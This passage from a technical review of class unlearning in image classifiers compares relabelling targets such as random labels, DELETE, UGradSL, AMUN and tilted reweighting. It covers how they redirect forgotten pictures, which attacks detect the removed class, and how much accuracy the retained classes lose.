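KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q_k log(q_k/p_k), which is zero when q and p are the same. It differs from the cross-entropy loss only by a term that does not depend on the student, so the push on each logit is still q_k − p_k. In their experiments, one epoch on the forget set and 30% of the retain set was enough.

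An untrained network spreads its probabilities roughly evenly, so the target for the example picture is about 0.25 for each class, including automobile. The student can therefore still classify some pictures correctly. After one CIFAR-10 class was removed, forget accuracy was 4.22% for ResNet-18 and 9.16% for All-CNN, compared with zero for the retrained models. Chundawat and colleagues regard this remaining accuracy as protection, since a network that is always wrong about one class would reveal which class it had forgotten.

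Their own measure suggests that the outputs become too random. It compares a model's outputs on the forget set with those of the untrained network and equals 1 when the two are identical. When they removed rockets from a broader class of vehicles, the score was 0.87 for the original model, 0.93 for the retrained model and 0.99 for the student. On this measure, the student was as far from the retrained model as the original was.

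The incompetent teacher can take very little compute. In some tests, an even distribution with a little random noise worked about as well as a network. Chundawat and colleagues also tried a teacher trained for one epoch on half of the retain set. This teacher has learned something about the retained classes but was not trained on the forgotten pictures, so its mistakes should resemble those of a retrained model. The distance between the student's and the retrained model's outputs fell from 0.04 to 0.02 for rockets but rose from 0.04 to 0.08 for mushrooms.

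Zhou and colleagues take the soft target from the original model instead. Let u be the forgotten class. They split the divergence between the target q and the network's output p into two parts:

KL(q ‖ p) = KL([q_u, 1 − q_u] ‖ [p_u, 1 − p_u]) + (1 − q_u) · KL(q̂ ‖ p̂)

The hats mark the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The first part concerns only how much probability the forgotten class keeps, and the second concerns how the other classes divide the rest. Every target that gives the forgotten class zero probability has the same first part, −log(1 − p_u), which is 3.51 for the example picture. The second part is 0.41 if the replacement label is "truck" and 2.30 if it is "frog".

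Their method, DELETE, makes the second part zero at the start. It sets the forgotten class's logit in a frozen copy of the original model to minus infinity and applies softmax to the rest. The other classes' probabilities keep their proportions, so the target for the example picture is 0.67 for truck, 0.23 for ship and 0.10 for frog. At first, training only pushes the automobile probability down. Ordinary relabelling supervises the unrelated classes badly because a hard label gives them all a target of zero, though Zhou and colleagues describe these classes as having no supervision.

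DELETE trained on the forget set alone and reduced forget accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero. Test accuracy on the retained classes was 95.03%, compared with 95.20% for the retrained model. Zhou and colleagues then made the target flatter by dividing the original model's logits by a temperature T before applying softmax:

| Temperature | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|
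| 1 (DELETE) | 0% | 95.03% |
| 5 | 0% | 76.92% |
| 10 | 0% | 30.38% |
| 15 | 0% | 18.81% |

As the temperature rises, the target approaches the average of random wrong labels. This experiment supports Chen and colleagues' first objection better than their own comparison does, because it changed only how the target is divided among the wrong classes. But it probably exaggerates the effect. Ordinary random labelling kept 82.18% in the same paper, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues left the learning rate at a value that suits DELETE but is too high for a flat target.

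DELETE assumes that the original model's second choices are those a retrained model would make. This seems reasonable for automobiles and trucks. When Zhou and colleagues removed dogs from a model that labels each region of a picture, both DELETE and retraining produced labels such as "cat" or "cow", though they give only examples, not counts. But the original model learned to tell automobiles from trucks and a retrained model did not, so the retrained model may give the label "truck" a much higher probability when shown an automobile. Tilted reweighting adjusts the proportions for this reason.

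Soft targets do not always protect the retained classes. Nahass and colleagues removed one CIFAR-10 class using the original model's raw outputs for the altered pictures as targets, and accuracy on the retained classes was 17% to 18%. When they used the single most likely class as a hard label instead, accuracy was 81% to 84%. DELETE uses the outputs for the unaltered pictures, which may partly explain its different result.

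*Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning* sets a target for gradient ascent, which moves away from the target instead of towards it. Ordinary label smoothing takes a little probability from the true class and shares it out among all K classes:

q = (1 − α) · (1 for the true class, 0 for the others) + α/K

The method, UGradSL, makes α negative. With four classes and α = −0.4, the smoothed label is 1.3 for automobile and −0.1 for each other class. These are no longer probabilities, but the loss formula still works. For the example picture, ascent then gives these pushes:

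| | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
| Ascent with the smoothed label | −0.33 | +0.12 | +0.107 | +0.103 |

Smoothing makes the push on the automobile logit eleven times as large, which mostly makes up for the weak gradient of a confident network. It also spreads the upward push more evenly, so the truck logit receives 36% of it instead of 67%. But ascent still has no stopping point, so the method depends on its retain term, which usually receives more than 90% of the weight. In a test on randomly chosen pictures, the basic version became unusable after more than 14 epochs.

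That version stops after a set number of passes through the forget set, and it left forget accuracy at 33.41% for a class of CIFAR-100. A slower version, UGradSL+, counts passes through the retain set instead and reduced forget accuracy to zero. The paper also describes setting α for each picture according to how many retained pictures have similar features. According to the text, α should be smaller when a forgotten picture has many such neighbours, but the algorithm computes a larger one.

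### Changing the picture as well as the label

*AMUN* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, 2025) uses adversarial examples differently from Boundary Shrink. For each forgotten picture, it searches for an altered copy that the original model misclassifies. It starts with a small limit on the change and doubles the limit until it finds one. The owner then fine-tunes the model on the altered copy, using the original model's wrong prediction as the label. The original picture normally stays in the training data with its true label, and the retain set is optional.

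The altered copy needs only a small correction because the network already predicts its label. But it lies very close to the original picture, which has a different label. To fit both, the network has to move the boundary between them and becomes less confident about the original. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also bound the distance between the unlearned and the retrained weights, and this bound is tighter when the altered copy is closer to the original. The proof assumes a convex loss, which neural networks do not have.

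AMUN fine-tunes on adversarially altered pictures with their adversarial labels. To check whether both the alteration and the label matter, experiments compared this with other combinations. One put the adversarial label on the original picture, much as Boundary Shrink does. Others used random wrong labels, or replaced the adversarial change with random noise of the same size. AMUN's combination preserved test accuracy best, and its advantage was greatest when the network trained on these pictures alone.

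These experiments removed random subsets of CIFAR-10 rather than whole classes. After the removal of a random tenth without access to the retain set, AMUN's forget accuracy was 94.28%, close to the retrained model's 94.49%. Random labelling and Boundary Shrink both left it at 100%, probably because the settings that preserved test accuracy were too weak to change anything. If the forget set were a whole class, such as automobiles, a forget accuracy near 94% would be a failure. The network would probably go on recognising automobiles as long as they kept their true labels in the training data. A version of AMUN for whole classes would therefore presumably have to leave out the original pictures, as Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues sometimes did with very large forget sets.

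### The rules side by side

Few of these papers report how many of the forgotten pictures the model assigns to each class, so the last column of the table is inferred mainly from the training targets. The second column lists the numbers for the example picture in the order automobile, truck, ship, frog.

| Rule | Target | Data needed | Expected redirection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong label | 1 for one wrong class; on average 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Forget set; retain set optional | Spread over many classes, or mostly one if nearly flat outputs share a tilt |
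| One fixed wrong label | 1 for the chosen class | Forget set; retain set optional | All to the chosen class |
| Boundary Shrink | 0, 1, 0, 0 | Forget set | Neighbouring classes, mainly truck |
| Boundary Expanding | 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the temporary class | Forget set | Whichever class has the highest remaining logit, sometimes still automobile |
| Untrained teacher | About 0.25 each | Forget set and part of the retain set | Spread, with some pictures still automobile |
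| DELETE | 0, 0.67, 0.23, 0.10 | Forget set | The original model's second choice |
| UGradSL | Away from 1.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | Forget set and retain set | Fairly even, with a slight preference for truck |
| AMUN | 1 for automobile on the original; 1 for the model's wrong answer on the altered copy | Forget set; retain set optional | Little, mainly lower confidence |

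## When forgotten examples all go to one wrong class

A classifier that no longer returns "automobile" still has to return some label for a picture of one. A confusion matrix shows which. It has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the test pictures of the row's class that received the column's label. Redirection is the pattern in the forgotten class's row, meaning the classes to which the model assigns the forgotten pictures and the share that each receives. Forget accuracy corresponds to only one cell of that row, so a value of zero is compatible with very different patterns. Here are three invented rows for 1,000 test pictures of automobiles:

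| Redirection | Automobile | Truck | Ship | Bird | Other six classes together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread | 0 | 111 | 111 | 111 | 667 |
| Mostly similar classes | 0 | 800 | 120 | 5 | 75 |
| One unrelated class | 0 | 5 | 5 | 960 | 30 |

A photo-sorting program with the last pattern would put nearly every car into the folder for birds. A second photograph of the same car would probably go there too. Many systems pass a picture to a person when the model's highest probability is low. This check would catch most cars if the model gave every class a nearly equal probability, but the model may instead have learned to label cars as birds with 95% probability, and the check would miss those.

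Sending the forgotten examples to one class also makes that class's label less reliable. Suppose the test set also contains 1,000 birds and the model labels 930 of them correctly. With the even spread, it also labels 111 automobiles "bird", so about 89% of the pictures with that label are birds. If it labels 960 automobiles "bird" instead, the figure falls to 49%. Accuracy on the retained classes doesn't change, because it counts only pictures whose true class is a retained one. The same happens to the "truck" label when most automobiles go there, although a user would find that mistake easier to understand.

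### Where the pictures went in one experiment

Few papers publish the forgotten class's row, or even its largest cell. An exception is Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*. They wanted to know whether SalUn's saliency mask makes a difference, so they ran the same unlearning procedure with that mask, with a random mask of the same size, and with no mask. The network was a ResNet-18, and the procedure was ten epochs of random labelling with a retain term. They forgot each CIFAR-10 class in turn, and ten of the CIFAR-100 classes, and noted the most common wrong label on held-out pictures of the forgotten class. The results without a mask were as follows:

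| CIFAR-10 class | Most common wrong label | Share | CIFAR-100 class | Most common wrong label | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Automobile | 91% | Apple | Aquarium fish | 72% |
| Automobile | Bird | 96% | Bicycle | Bottle | 70% |
| Bird | Cat | 65% | Bus | Butterfly | 39% |
| Cat | Deer | 87% | Cloud | Cockroach | 64% |
| Deer | Dog | 93% | Dolphin | Whale | 31% |
| Dog | Frog | 88% | Lion | Lizard | 74% |
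| Frog | Horse | 90% | Maple tree | Motorcycle | 42% |
| Horse | Ship | 90% | Pear | Pickup truck | 67% |
| Ship | Truck | 96% | Rose | Sea | 42% |
| Truck | Airplane | 95% | Tank | Telephone | 50% |

When a CIFAR-10 class is forgotten, between 65% and 96% of its pictures go to one dominant wrong class. For each of the ten classes, the dominant wrong class was the same with either mask. Habbati and colleagues conclude that the pattern depends mainly on the geometry of the learned features, so the model assigns pictures of a forgotten class to a neighbouring class whichever weights the owner allows to change.

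Alphabetical order, which both datasets use to number their classes, explains the table much better than similarity does. All ten CIFAR-10 classes went to the next class in the list, with the last one, truck, going back to the first, airplane. Nine of the ten CIFAR-100 classes in the table also went to the next one. The exception is dolphin, which went to whale instead of elephant. Some of the moves do look like moves to a similar class, such as ship to truck or deer to dog. But automobile went to bird, although automobiles look more like trucks, and tank went to telephone, which it has no obvious resemblance to.

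In the CIFAR-10 results, examples of each forgotten class go to the next class in alphabetical order, and those of the last class go to the first. A network is not given this order. If each class were equally likely to go to any of the nine others, this pattern would occur about once in 3.5 billion attempts. Distances between classes in feature space do not explain it well either. If every class went to its nearest neighbour by a symmetric distance, the two closest classes would go to each other, but no two classes do this because the moves form a single loop through all ten.

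The likeliest explanation is that the code gave every forgotten picture the same replacement label:

y′ = (y + 1) mod K

Here the classes are numbered from 0 to K − 1, and "mod K" sends the last class to the first. This differs from the paper's procedure, which draws the label uniformly from all the wrong classes. A uniform draw can also produce a dominant wrong class if the outputs are nearly uniform and slightly favor the same wrong class, but there is no reason for that preference to follow the class numbers.

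The exceptions also fit a label shift. With the saliency mask, buses went mostly to streetcar, maple trees to willow tree and dolphins to whale. With the random mask, dolphins went to elephant, the next class in the list. So the features seem to matter on CIFAR-100, where the forget set has only 500 pictures and the replacement label has less effect on predictions for new ones. These sensible exceptions also make it unlikely that the analysis attached the wrong names to the predictions. The label shift is still an inference from the results, but Habbati and colleagues have released their code, which should show how the runs assigned the labels.

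If the inference is right, the agreement among the three conditions is weak evidence about feature geometry, because all three used the same label in training. The comparison of masks is still fair for the same reason, but it would apply to a fixed wrong label, not to random ones. The results would then confirm, fairly unsurprisingly, that a network trained to label automobiles as birds does the same with new automobiles. We would still not know how often truly random labels produce a dominant wrong class.

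### What a retrained model does with the missing class

Assigning most forgotten examples to one wrong class is not a failure in itself, since a model retrained without that class also favours a few classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that a network retrained without automobiles labelled most of them as trucks. They repeated the experiment for every class of CIFAR-10, and each time the retrained model assigned most of the missing class to a few similar ones. In CIFAR-100, a model trained without beavers most often labelled them as shrews. In a plot of the retrained CIFAR-10 network's features, automobiles merge with trucks, whereas in the original network the two classes form separate clusters.

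This pattern comes from the data, not from any instruction to the network. A network trained without automobiles still learns that wheels, windows and metal surfaces count towards "truck", and nothing in the retain set teaches it to tell automobiles from trucks. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that removing the original model's automobile probability and rescaling the others underestimates this bias towards "truck".

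Some classes have no single obvious neighbour. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny (2025), in *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning*, removed willow trees from a CIFAR-100 classifier with a method designed to imitate retraining. The model then labelled 25% of the willow pictures as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oak trees, and the remaining 44% as other classes. A method should therefore be judged by whether the unlearned model assigns the pictures to the same classes as the retrained one, not by whether one class dominates.

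### A membership test for whole classes

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this question into an attack. The attacker receives a model and the name of a class, and has to decide whether the model once trained on that class and then unlearned it, or never trained on it. Earlier tests in this literature concentrate on the probability of the forgotten class, whereas this one looks at the class nearest to it:

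1. Train a few models from scratch without the forgotten class. The main experiments used three.
2. For each retained class, such as "truck", take the truck logit that a retrained model gives to every test picture of a retained class. Train a simple two-way classifier to tell trucks from the rest by this one number.
3. Apply the classifier to test pictures of automobiles, and record the share that it accepts as trucks.
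4. Repeat this for the other retained classes. The class with the highest share, averaged over the retrained models, is the nearest neighbour.
5. Train the same kind of classifier on the unlearned model's logits for that neighbour, and compare the share of automobiles that it accepts with the share for the retrained models.

The best score is the retrained model's, neither higher nor lower. For ResNet-18, the results were:

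| Model | Automobiles accepted as trucks | Beavers accepted as shrews |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 90.10% | 74.87% |
| Fine-tuned on the retain set | 76.65% | 56.76% |
| Random labels | 35.18% | 11.08% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 21.53% | 13.73% |
| SalUn | 6.51% | 6.53% |
| Tilted reweighting | 83.63% | 71.42% |

Random labels fail this test because they are as likely to be frog as truck. The result for Boundary Unlearning is more surprising, since that method is designed to give each picture the label of a neighbouring class. This may be because the neighbour differs from picture to picture, whereas the retrained model's predictions lean the same way across the whole forgotten class. SalUn's mask is unlikely to explain the large difference between SalUn and random labels, because Habbati and colleagues found the same redirection on CIFAR-10 with and without the mask. Differences in training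 settings are a more likely cause.

The test does not measure redirection directly. It checks one logit at a time, so an automobile may count as a truck even if another class has a higher logit and determines the label. It also covers only the nearest class. A score of 6.51% means that few automobiles have truck-like logits, but the model could be spreading automobiles evenly across classes or labeling them all "bird", which would have very different consequences for a user.

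An attacker does not need the original training data. In another version of the experiment, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training set in half, trained the model under attack on one half, and let the attacker train a single reference model on the other. The reference model scored 83.1%, compared with 26.1% for random labels and 2.1% for SalUn.

### Tilting the target towards similar classes

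Tilted reweighting, the method in the last row of the table, is the response of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues to their own attack. It starts from DELETE's soft target and shifts it towards classes that resemble the forgotten one:

q_k = p̃_k · exp(β s_k) / (sum of p̃_j · exp(β s_j) over the retained classes j)

Here p̃_k is DELETE's target for class k, s_k is a score for its similarity to the forgotten class, and β sets the strength of the tilt. When β is zero, the target does not change. The network trains towards q on the forget set and towards the true labels on the retain set.

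The similarity scores come from the last layer of the original network, which has a vector of weights for each class. If two vectors point in nearly the same direction, the network relies on similar features for both classes. The method compresses the vectors to 32 dimensions, computes the cosine of the angle between the forgotten class's vector and each of the others, and converts the cosines into scores that add up to 1. For automobile, the highest cosines were 0.937 for truck, 0.922 for ship and 0.919 for airplane.

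These values are close together, so the tilt is mild. Without it, each of the nine classes has a weight of about 0.11. At the default setting, β = 10, truck's weight rises to 0.15, about 1.4 times the average of the other eight. The example picture from the comparison of rules had a DELETE target of 0.67 for truck, 0.23 for ship and 0.10 for frog. A boost of this size would change those values to roughly 0.74, 0.18 and 0.08.

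There is a mathematical reason for this particular formula. Among all targets that give the forgotten class zero probability and have a chosen average similarity Σ q_k s_k, the tilted one has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's output. It therefore adds the preference for similar classes while changing as little else as possible. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues also show when the tilt helps. Let r be the retrained model's output and F(β) = KL(r ‖ q) the distance that remains. Then

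F′(β) = Σ q_k s_k − Σ r_k s_k

If the retrained model puts more weight on similar classes than the untilted target does, this derivative is negative at β = 0, and a small tilt brings the target closer to r. As β increases, the distance falls until the two averages are equal, then rises. The proof does not show that the retrained model puts more weight on similar classes, which is an empirical observation. An owner also cannot find the best β from the formula without knowing r.

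The experiments tested several values on automobiles:

| β | Test accuracy on retained classes | Automobiles accepted as trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.35% | 47.2% |
| 5 | 94.37% | 76.1% |
| 10 | 94.28% | 82.1% |
| 15 | 93.78% | 87.8% |
| 20 | 77.67% | 98.6% |
| Retrained model | 94.58% | 90.1% |

The first row suggests that DELETE's kind of target closes only part of the gap to the retrained model. At β = 20, the preference for trucks overshoots, and the retained classes lose almost 17 points of accuracy. β = 15 comes closest to the retrained score, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used 10 in all their comparisons to protect the retained classes. At β = 10, forget accuracy was zero and the average score over the ten CIFAR-10 classes was 95.82%, compared with 95.27% for the retrained models and 49.21% for random labels.

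Computing the similarity separately for each forgotten picture lowered the score from 82.1% to 65.6%. The proposed explanation is that retraining moves the whole class towards its neighbours with little variation between pictures, so picture-by-picture scores add detail that the retrained model does not have. This result counts against the idea, behind several relabelling rules, that each picture needs its own label.

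A stronger attack, U-LiRA, still detects the difference. It trains several unlearned and several retrained models, learns how their outputs on forgotten pictures differ, and uses this to classify new outputs. Its accuracy against tilted reweighting was 71.12%, where 50% is chance. Its accuracy was much higher against random labels (96.79%) but only slightly higher against fine-tuning on the retain set alone (72.57%), which uses no replacement labels. The tilt corrects the feature that the class-level test measures, but other traces of the forgotten class remain.

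The imitation weakens further with repeated removal requests. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed CIFAR-100 classes one after another, the average class-level score fell from 96.29% after one class to 92.31% after five and 87.07% after ten. They suspect that each new round of training disturbs the classes forgotten earlier, because all classes share the same weights. The comparison has no retrained scores for these sets of classes, so part of the fall could come from the choice of classes. Removing a class can also reduce accuracy on similar classes. In their experiment, accuracy on maple trees dropped from 73% to 47% after willow trees were removed.

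### Finding out which class is missing

The class-level test assumes that the attacker already knows which class was forgotten. Finding that class is usually easier than running the test, because anyone with a few pictures of every class can run them through the model and see which label it never predicts. A company that removes a person from a face-recognition system may therefore reveal whom it removed, however the model redirects that person's pictures.

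Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Label Leakage Attacks in Machine Unlearning*, showed that an attacker can identify the forgotten class without any real images. The attack starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels to raise the model's probability for one class as far as possible, then repeats this for every other class. For a retained class, the resulting image looks like noise to a person, but the model assigns it to that class with high confidence. For the forgotten class, the highest probability the search reaches is usually much lower. The attacker calculates the mean and standard deviation of these maxima and flags as forgotten the classes whose maxima fall well below the mean.

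With access to the weights, this attack correctly identified the removed class 98.45% of the time on average when one class out of ten was removed. It scored 100% against models fine-tuned on random labels and 99.75% against retrained models. The result for retrained models is more important. No training step raised the missing class's logit in those models, and this leaves a trace that methods imitating retraining can't be expected to hide. The retrained model is therefore the wrong standard for an owner who wants to keep the identity of the removed class secret.

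The success rates need careful reading because Zheng and colleagues count each class, forgotten or retained, as one decision and compare the results with a 50% baseline for random guessing. When one of ten classes is missing, an attacker who never names a forgotten class is right in 90% of these decisions. The version of the attack that uses only the model's outputs, and improves the pictures by trial and error, did worse than that, at 77.75%. When three classes were missing, never naming one would score 70%, and the same attack scored 75.89%.

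Sending all forgotten examples to one wrong class can reveal that the model was once trained on the forgotten class. Retraining without automobiles can hide this, although it cannot hide that the "automobile" class is missing. A model that never trained on automobiles would label them "truck", so anyone who knows this can tell that an unlearned model labeling them "bird" was once trained on them.

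### Comparing the whole row

An owner can check for this by putting the forgotten class's row next to that of a retrained model. The pictures should be test pictures, since a network can memorise the replacement labels of those it trained on. One number then summarises the difference:

distance = ½ · (sum of |u_k − r_k| over all classes k)

Here u_k and r_k are the shares of pictures that the unlearned and the retrained model assign to class k. The distance is the share of pictures that would have to move to another column for the two rows to match. If the retrained model has the row "mostly similar classes" from the first table, the even spread is about 70% away from it, and the row in which most automobiles become birds is 95.5% away, although forget accuracy is zero in all three. Two models retrained from different random starting weights will also differ, and the distance between them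 shows how large a difference must be to matter.

Most owners hope to avoid retraining, but the reference model need not be perfect. The attack with half of the CIFAR-10 pictures worked with a single reference model trained on different data from the attacked model, which suggests that a smaller training run can reveal the main neighbours. If even that takes too much compute, the original model's second choices give a rough idea of the right classes, though they understate the concentration. If most forgotten examples go to a class that the original model almost never confused with the forgotten one, that needs an explanation.

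The replacement labels are even easier to check, because the owner can count how often each one occurs before training starts. A uniform random draw spreads the pictures about evenly over the wrong classes, while a label shift assigns them all to one.

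## How much accuracy the retained classes lose

Fine-tuning on changed labels for automobiles also affects how the network classifies ships and frogs, because all classes share the same weights. The average loss is the drop in test accuracy on the retained classes, measured against either the original model or one retrained without the removed class. The drop from the original is what the owner gives up by unlearning. Comparing the original with the retrained model shows how much accuracy would have been lost anyway by removing the class. The two models' accuracies can differ by several points, so the same result may be a loss against one and a gain against the other.

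### Training on the forget set alone

Zhou and colleagues removed one of the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet from a ResNet-18. They trained for 20 epochs without the retain set and searched for the best learning rate for each method.

| Model | Test accuracy on retained classes | Against the original | Against the retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.15% | | −0.27 |
| Retrained | 64.42% | +0.27 | |
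| Random labels | 58.84% | −5.31 | −5.58 |
| Boundary Shrink | 57.85% | −6.30 | −6.57 |
| Boundary Expanding | 58.88% | −5.27 | −5.54 |
| Untrained ("bad") teacher | 59.02% | −5.13 | −5.40 |
| SalUn | 59.67% | −4.48 | −4.75 |
| DELETE | 62.15% | −2.00 | −2.27 |

The untrained teacher and SalUn apparently ran without their usual retain term in this test.

A loss of five points is large compared with the number of pictures forgotten. The test set has 50 pictures per class. Random labels reduced the number of pictures recognised in the forgotten class from 33 to one, but the network also lost about 528 correct answers, net, among the 9,950 pictures of the other classes. That is more than 16 additional errors on retained classes for each picture it stopped recognising. Accuracy on the retain set understates the damage, since it fell by only 2.4 points, from 99.98% to 97.58%.

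The same paper covers six other combinations of data and network, again with one class removed and no retain set. VGG-16 is an older convolutional network, and Swin-T and ViT-S are transformers, which process a picture as a set of patches. The table shows test accuracy on the retained classes.

| Data and network | Original | Retrained | Random labels | Boundary Shrink | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
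| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.31% | 95.20% | 82.18% | 84.56% | 95.03% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 92.02% | 92.49% | 88.16% | 82.79% | 92.08% |
| CIFAR-10, Swin-T | 82.68% | 82.77% | 70.42% | 58.18% | 83.61% |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-S | 75.73% | 76.44% | 68.51% | 65.59% | 77.21% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 77.79% | 77.64% | 66.99% | 68.46% | 76.57% |
| Ten faces, ResNet-18 | 99.22% | 98.89% | 97.22% | 97.33% | 97.67% |

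Fine-tuning on random labels lowers accuracy on the retained classes by between 2 and 13 points compared with the original model, and by nearly the same amount compared with the retrained one. On CIFAR-10, the loss ranges from 3.9 points with VGG-16 to 13.1 with ResNet-18, so the loss on one network is a poor guide to the loss on another. The retained classes lost more accuracy with Boundary Shrink than with random labels in four of the seven settings, including Tiny ImageNet, although Boundary Shrink was meant to protect them better.

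DELETE's accuracy on the retained classes was within about two points of the original model's in every case, and on the two transformers it was higher than that of both reference models. Accuracy can rise because some pictures that the original model mistook for the forgotten class can now receive their true label.

The retained classes can lose much more accuracy when the model labels every pixel of a picture. Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy by intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together. For the retained classes, it was 71.55% after retraining, 68.93% with DELETE and only 45.06% with random labels. With random labels, it was still 22.26% for the class to be forgotten. They report no figure for the original model in this test.

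### Training on the retain set as well

The retain term prevents most of this loss of accuracy. Zhou and colleagues ran two of the methods with and without the retain set. On CIFAR-10, including it raised test accuracy on the retained classes from 87.13% to 94.98% for the untrained teacher and from 70.18% to 93.91% for SalUn. On CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 71.38% to 77.63% for the untrained teacher and from 59.73% to 74.27% for SalUn.

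Two other papers also appear to test random labels with the retain set. All results in the next table are for removing one class from a ResNet-18. "Fine-tuned" means trained further on the retain set alone, without replacement labels.

| Source and data | Original | Retrained | Fine-tuned | Random labels | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 95.31% | 95.20% | 93.83% | not tested | 93.91% |
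| Zhou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 77.79% | 77.64% | 74.15% | not tested | 74.27% |
| Fan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | not given | 92.47% | 94.78% | 94.52% | 94.56% |
| *Label Smoothing*, CIFAR-10 | not given | 94.50% | 94.13% | 95.50% | 80.49% |
| *Label Smoothing*, CIFAR-100 | not given | 71.10% | 71.46% | 77.31% | 75.02% |
| *Label Smoothing*, ImageNet | not given | 69.57% | 69.25% | 62.93% | 62.72% |

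In the first two rows, SalUn loses 1.4 and 3.5 points against the original model, and so does fine-tuning without any wrong labels. The remaining loss therefore seems to come from further training, with the replacement labels adding little or nothing.

A weak retrained model is probably why random labels appear to do better than retraining in the next three rows, by as much as 6.2 points. When Fan and colleagues retrained without a random tenth of CIFAR-10, the model scored 94.26% on all ten classes, so it must have averaged at least 93.6% on any nine of them. Their model retrained on nine complete classes reached only 92.47%.

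The CIFAR-100 result has a similar problem. In the same paper's test on scattered examples, Boundary Expanding hardly changed the model, which still gave 99.99% of the pictures it was meant to forget their old label. Its test accuracy was 78.26%. If the original model scored about the same, random labels lowered accuracy by roughly one point, even though the result was six points higher than the retrained model's.

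ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and more than a million training pictures, is the exception. Random labels left accuracy on the retained classes 6.6 points below the retrained model's, while fine-tuning on the retain set lost almost nothing. But the model fine-tuned on the retain set still gave 47.58% of the forgotten pictures their old label, and the random-label model gave none of them their old label. The random-label model may also have had less time to recover, since it trained for only 1.17 hours, compared with 2.87 hours for fine-tuning on the retain set and 26.18 hours for retraining.

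### Scattered examples and the Deep Unlearn ranking

In the largest comparison, Cadet and colleagues tested 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network. They removed a random tenth of the training data and caution that their findings may not carry over to removing whole classes. They scored each method by dividing its retain, forget and test accuracy by the retrained model's and adding up the distances of the three ratios from 1. They then sorted the methods into a best, a middle and a worst group for each combination.

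Random labels, redrawn at every epoch, were in the best group five times and in the middle group four times. They share fifth rank, but eight methods rank above them because tied methods share a rank. Fine-tuning on the retain set shares first place with Masked Small Gradients, which resets the weights with the smallest gradients and then trains on the retain set. SalUn is fourth. In the ranking by resistance to membership inference, random labels are fourth, again behind eight methods.

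The ranking mixes retained accuracy with forgetting, so the accuracies themselves are more useful here. These are the test accuracies for ResNet-18:

| Data | Original | Retrained | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 93% | 92% | 92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85% | 87% | 84% |
| CIFAR-100 | 56% | 55% | 52% |
| UTKFace (age groups) | 76% | 76% | 73% |

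The retained classes lose at most about four points of accuracy compared with the original model and three compared with the retrained model. An owner may see larger losses in practice, because Cadet and colleagues used the retrained model's accuracy to choose the settings.

### What raises or lowers the cost

After the retain term, the learning rate is probably the most important setting. Results from Boundary Shrink, which uses only the forget set, show how much such settings matter. When Fan and colleagues used it to remove a CIFAR-10 class, test accuracy on the retained classes was 91.94%, but the model still recognised 20.40% of the forgotten pictures. Zhou and colleagues reduced that share to 0.28%, but their retained accuracy was only 84.56%. Larger steps remove more of the forgotten class but also lower retained accuracy more, so retained accuracy is hard to compare between papers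 unless forget accuracy is similar.

Forget accuracy only partly explains how much accuracy the retained classes lose. In *Label Smoothing Improves Machine Unlearning*, Boundary Shrink left 6.31% accuracy on the forgotten class and 92.89% on the retained classes. SalUn's retained accuracy was 80.49% in that paper but about 94% in the other two, although all three used the retain set, the same data and the same network. A single published result may therefore reflect how well someone tuned the method as much as the method itself.

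Training for more epochs can repair earlier damage to the other classes if there is a retain term, but without one, each extra epoch adds updates that do nothing to protect them. UGradSL kept 86.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while UGradSL+, which trains for longer on the retain set, kept 94.29% and also forgot more. None of these papers varies only the number of epochs for random labels.

The number of updates in an epoch also depends on the size of the forget set. With batches of 128 pictures, one pass through a CIFAR-10 class takes 40 updates, while one pass through a CIFAR-100 class takes four. Settings that work for one forget set may therefore be too strong or too weak for another.

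The cost also rises with the number of classes removed. Zhou and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-100 without the retain set:

| Classes removed | Original | Retrained | Random labels | DELETE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.79% | 77.64% | 66.99% | 76.57% |
| 2 | 77.66% | 78.09% | 65.97% | 76.78% |
| 5 | 77.72% | 78.63% | 63.51% | 77.76% |
| 10 | 77.54% | 79.08% | 59.97% | 77.61% |
| 20 | 77.74% | 80.35% | 59.35% | 79.30% |

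As more classes are removed, random labels leave retained accuracy further below the original model's, with the gap growing from 10.8 to 18.4 points. The gap to the retrained model grows from 10.7 to 21.0 points, because the retrained model improves when it has fewer classes to confuse. With 20 classes removed, DELETE is 1.6 points more accurate than the original model but 1.1 points less accurate than the retrained one. For these figures, Zhou and colleagues chose a learning rate for each case. When they kept it fixed as the number of classes changed, every method except DELETE either lost more retained accuracy or forgot less.

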